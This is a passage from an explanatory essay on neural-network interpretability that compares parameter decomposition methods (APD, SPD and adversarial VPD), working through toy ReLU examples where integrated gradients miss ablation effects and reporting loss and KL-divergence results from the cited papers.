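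To rule out such cases, Braun and colleagues require that the output also stay the same when inactive components are removed partly and in any combination:

f(x; Σ_c m_c P_c) ≈ f(x; θ₀).

Active components keep m_c = 1, while each inactive component can have any m_c from 0 to 1. The specialists fail this test. For example, removing only the hundredth component leaves a sum of 99 unrelated networks, which we have no reason to expect to work.

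With two inactive components, the allowed fractions fill a square, and with a thousand they fill a thousand-dimensional cube. There are too many points to check, so APD uses gradient attributions instead, which measure slopes only at the corner where every component is intact. Integrated gradients adds up the slopes along the cube's diagonal, which is the straight path that removes all the inactive components together. Increases and decreases in the loss along this path can cancel in the sum.

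Suppose two weights, both equal to 1, feed two ReLU neurons, and the output is

ReLU(w₁ + w₂) − 2 · ReLU(w₁ + w₂ − 1).

This function is zero when the weights add up to 0 or 2 and peaks at 1 in between. The behavioral loss is the squared output, because the original output is zero. Shrinking both weights together gives:

| Fraction of each weight left | Output | Behavioral loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
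| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The loss rises to 1 and falls back to 0, so its slope integrates to zero along the path. Because the two weights are interchangeable, each gets an attribution of zero. An attribution method based on this path would therefore treat both weights as inactive, and removing both would not reveal the mistake, because the loss is still 0. But ablating either weight alone changes the output from 0 to 1. Using more integration steps would not help, because zero is the correct value of the integral.

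Replacing APD's single gradient with integrated gradients on the shared path would have made APD worse on this network. The output has a slope of −1 at the trained weights, so the single gradient correctly predicts a change of 1 for each weight.

### Learning what can be ablated

Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (SPD) tests partial ablations during training instead of estimating their effects. Bushnaq and colleagues had used an early version of the random-ablation loss only to check results until Stefan Heimersheim, a co-author of the APD paper, suggested training on it.

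SPD splits each weight matrix into rank-one matrices called subcomponents, which researchers can later combine into larger components. A small network for each subcomponent looks at how strongly the layer's input activates it and predicts its causal importance, a number g between 0 and 1. SPD then multiplies the subcomponent by a random fraction, called a mask:

m = g + (1 − g)r, with r drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

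A subcomponent with importance g = 1 always stays intact. With g = 0.95 it can lose up to 5% of its size, and with g = 0 it can lose any amount. SPD runs the network with all subcomponents masked in this way and trains it to match the original output. This alone would encourage an importance of 1 for every subcomponent, so SPD also penalizes high importances. Lowering an importance reduces the penalty but allows larger ablations.

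One random draw per training step was enough in the experiments. Over many steps, the draws cover many combinations, whereas APD tested only the removal of everything outside its shortlist.

Causal importance is not the same as either the effect of ablating a component alone or its share of a joint ablation. The serial and redundant pairs from earlier show this. If the output must not change at all, the lowest importances that SPD could assign are:

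| | Serial pair: w₁w₂ | Redundant pair: min(1, w₁ + w₂) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss effect of ablating one weight alone | 1 | 0 |
| Share of each weight on the shared path | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Lowest possible causal importances | 1 and 1 | Any two numbers that add up to 1 |

In the redundant pair, one weight can have an importance of 1 and the other 0, which means that the network needs only one of them. Neither the shares nor the individual effects show this. The penalty is the sum of the importances, each raised to a power p, and it favors this solution if p is below 1 but favors 0.5 for each weight if p is above 1.

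### Random masks compared with a straight path

On the straight path, all inactive components keep the same fraction of their size. Random masks give each component its own fraction, so they can reach any part of the cube. SPD also squares the difference in outputs at each sampled point, so differences at separate points can't cancel.

Measuring the loss itself at points along the path, instead of integrating its slope, would solve only part of the problem. It would catch the rise and fall in the last example. It would miss a violation in a network that outputs w₁ − w₂, with both weights at 1, because the output stays at zero along the whole diagonal. In both networks, ablating one weight alone raises the behavioral loss to 1:

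| | Peaked output | w₁ − w₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Total from integrated gradients | 0 | 0 |
| Highest loss on the straight path | 1 | 0 |
| Average loss with random masks | 0.5 | 0.17 |

The last row assumes that both weights have zero importance. The random masks reveal the problem in both networks, so training would increase the importances.

SPD still uses gradients to learn. When it adjusts an importance, the average slope of the mismatch between outputs is

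average of (1 − r_c) × ∂B/∂m_c.

Integrated gradients also averages ∂B/∂m_c, but only along the diagonal. SPD averages it over all permitted masks and gives more weight to severe ablations, for which r_c is small. SPD uses this average to improve a prediction, not as the final score. The derivative is always zero when every component is intact, but is generally nonzero in the ablated networks that SPD samples.

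### Did dropping attributions make the difference?

SPD did better than APD on the networks that both methods decomposed. On the networks that compress features, Bushnaq and colleagues compared each column of the original weight matrix with its closest match in the decomposition. A perfect match would score 1 on both measures:

| | APD | SPD |
|---|---|---|
| Direction, 5 features in 2 dimensions | 0.998 | 1.000 |
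| Length, 5 features in 2 dimensions | 0.893 | 0.993 |
| Direction, 40 features in 10 dimensions | 0.996 | 1.000 |
| Length, 40 features in 10 dimensions | 0.935 | 1.010 |

SPD also succeeded on a model with an added layer that passes its input through unchanged, while APD failed. SPD correctly split the two-dimensional version of that layer into two rank-one pieces, even though it had 20 available.

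APD and SPD gave different decompositions of the network that computes 100 functions with 50 neurons. Both split the incoming weights into 100 pieces, one per function. APD split the outgoing weights the same way, but SPD split them into 50 pieces that are almost always active together and so form one large component. Bushnaq and colleagues think that SPD's result is right and that APD's error came from a poor choice of the number of active components. The "known" answer for this network had therefore depended partly on the method.

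SPD also decomposed a three-layer version that was too difficult for APD, but its results on the two- and three-layer networks varied with the random starting values.

These results don't rule out that better attributions would have been enough to make APD work. Bushnaq and colleagues give four likely reasons for SPD's robustness, and only one is that it no longer relies on gradient attributions. SPD also doesn't need the number of active components in advance, lets every subcomponent learn from every input, and doesn't use APD's simplicity penalty. They blame that penalty for APD's shortened columns, which integrated gradients would not have fixed.

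"Stochastic Parameter Decomposition" addresses integrated gradients directly, saying that SPD's learned importances are likely much better estimates than even somewhat sophisticated attribution methods provide. This judgment is plausible but isn't based on a comparison. A fair test would change only the attributions in APD, replacing them first with integrated gradients and then with measured ablations.

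### A decomposition that uses only local gradients

Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey proposed a different method in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, it computes gradients of a loss between the network's output and a baseline output. It then looks for low-rank directions in parameter space that can reconstruct these gradients, using only a few directions at a time.

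The baseline output must differ from the network's own output on the same input. Otherwise the gradient would be zero, as it is for the behavioral loss. For a single output f and baseline value b, the squared difference (f − b)² has the gradient 2(f − b)∇f, so changing b can rescale or reverse the gradient but can't otherwise change its direction in parameter space.

The method finds directions in which small changes to the weights affect the output, and it doesn't need to predict what happens when a whole component is removed. But if a softmax is saturated, ∇f is close to zero for the weights behind it, so those weights contribute little to the gradients that the method is meant to reconstruct. SPD can find such weights because it ablates them by large amounts.

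### Searching for the worst ablation

Random masks also have a weakness, which is that they can miss the combinations of ablations that change the output most. Suppose 1,200 inactive subcomponents affect an output, half by +1 and half by −1, so they cancel. Random masks typically shift the output by about 10, because most of the changes still cancel. Ablating exactly the 600 negative ones shifts it by 600, but random sampling would practically never produce that combination.

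*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq et al.) introduced adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which searches for such combinations. VPD keeps SPD's random masks and adds masks found by following the gradient toward a larger mismatch with the original output. Like integrated gradients, VPD computes gradients in partly ablated networks, but it uses them to update the masks instead of summing them along a fixed line.

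When they applied VPD to their language model, an average of only 205 of the 9,972 subcomponents still in use had an importance above zero at a given position in the text, about 2%. To put the loss in perspective, they also estimated how much of the original training would have produced an equally good model:

| What remains of the network | Loss | Equivalent share of original training |
|---|---|---|
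| Original network | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Subcomponents with random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The loss rises slightly even with all subcomponents because they don't add up exactly to the trained weights. Random masks raise the loss by 0.13, which is like undoing almost three quarters of the training.

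Adversarial masks can do far more damage. The researchers measured it by the KL divergence between the two models' predictions, which is zero when the predictions are identical. The search optimized one group of settings for 128 texts at once and could ablate subcomponents only as far as their importances allowed:

| Steps in the search for harmful masks | KL divergence from the original |
|---|---|
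| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For comparison, setting all weight matrices to zero gives 67.2. The decomposition holds up moderately well against 20 steps but not against 160. After 320 steps, ablations that should have been harmless do 60% as much damage as removing every weight matrix. Testing only a few random masks would have made the decomposition look much more robust.

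Bushnaq and colleagues don't consider complete robustness necessary. One reason to agree is that networks may store many mechanisms in overlapping weights. If they do, Braun and colleagues expect inactive components to add a little noise to the output. A thorough search can make thousands of small errors add up when they would normally cancel, so some of the damage may come from this noise and not from components that the method wrongly classified as unimportant. The KL divergence alone can't distinguish these two causes.

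More direct evidence comes from tracing how the language model produces particular outputs. When Bushnaq and colleagues did this, adversarial ablation seemed important for correctly identifying which subcomponents the output depends on. This supports the stricter test, but it is an observation from these examples, not a measured error rate. We can't tell from VPD's overall performance how much the adversarial masks contributed, because VPD also differs from SPD in other ways. For instance, it penalizes subcomponents that are important on many tokens, to discourage a single subcomponent from doing several unrelated jobs.
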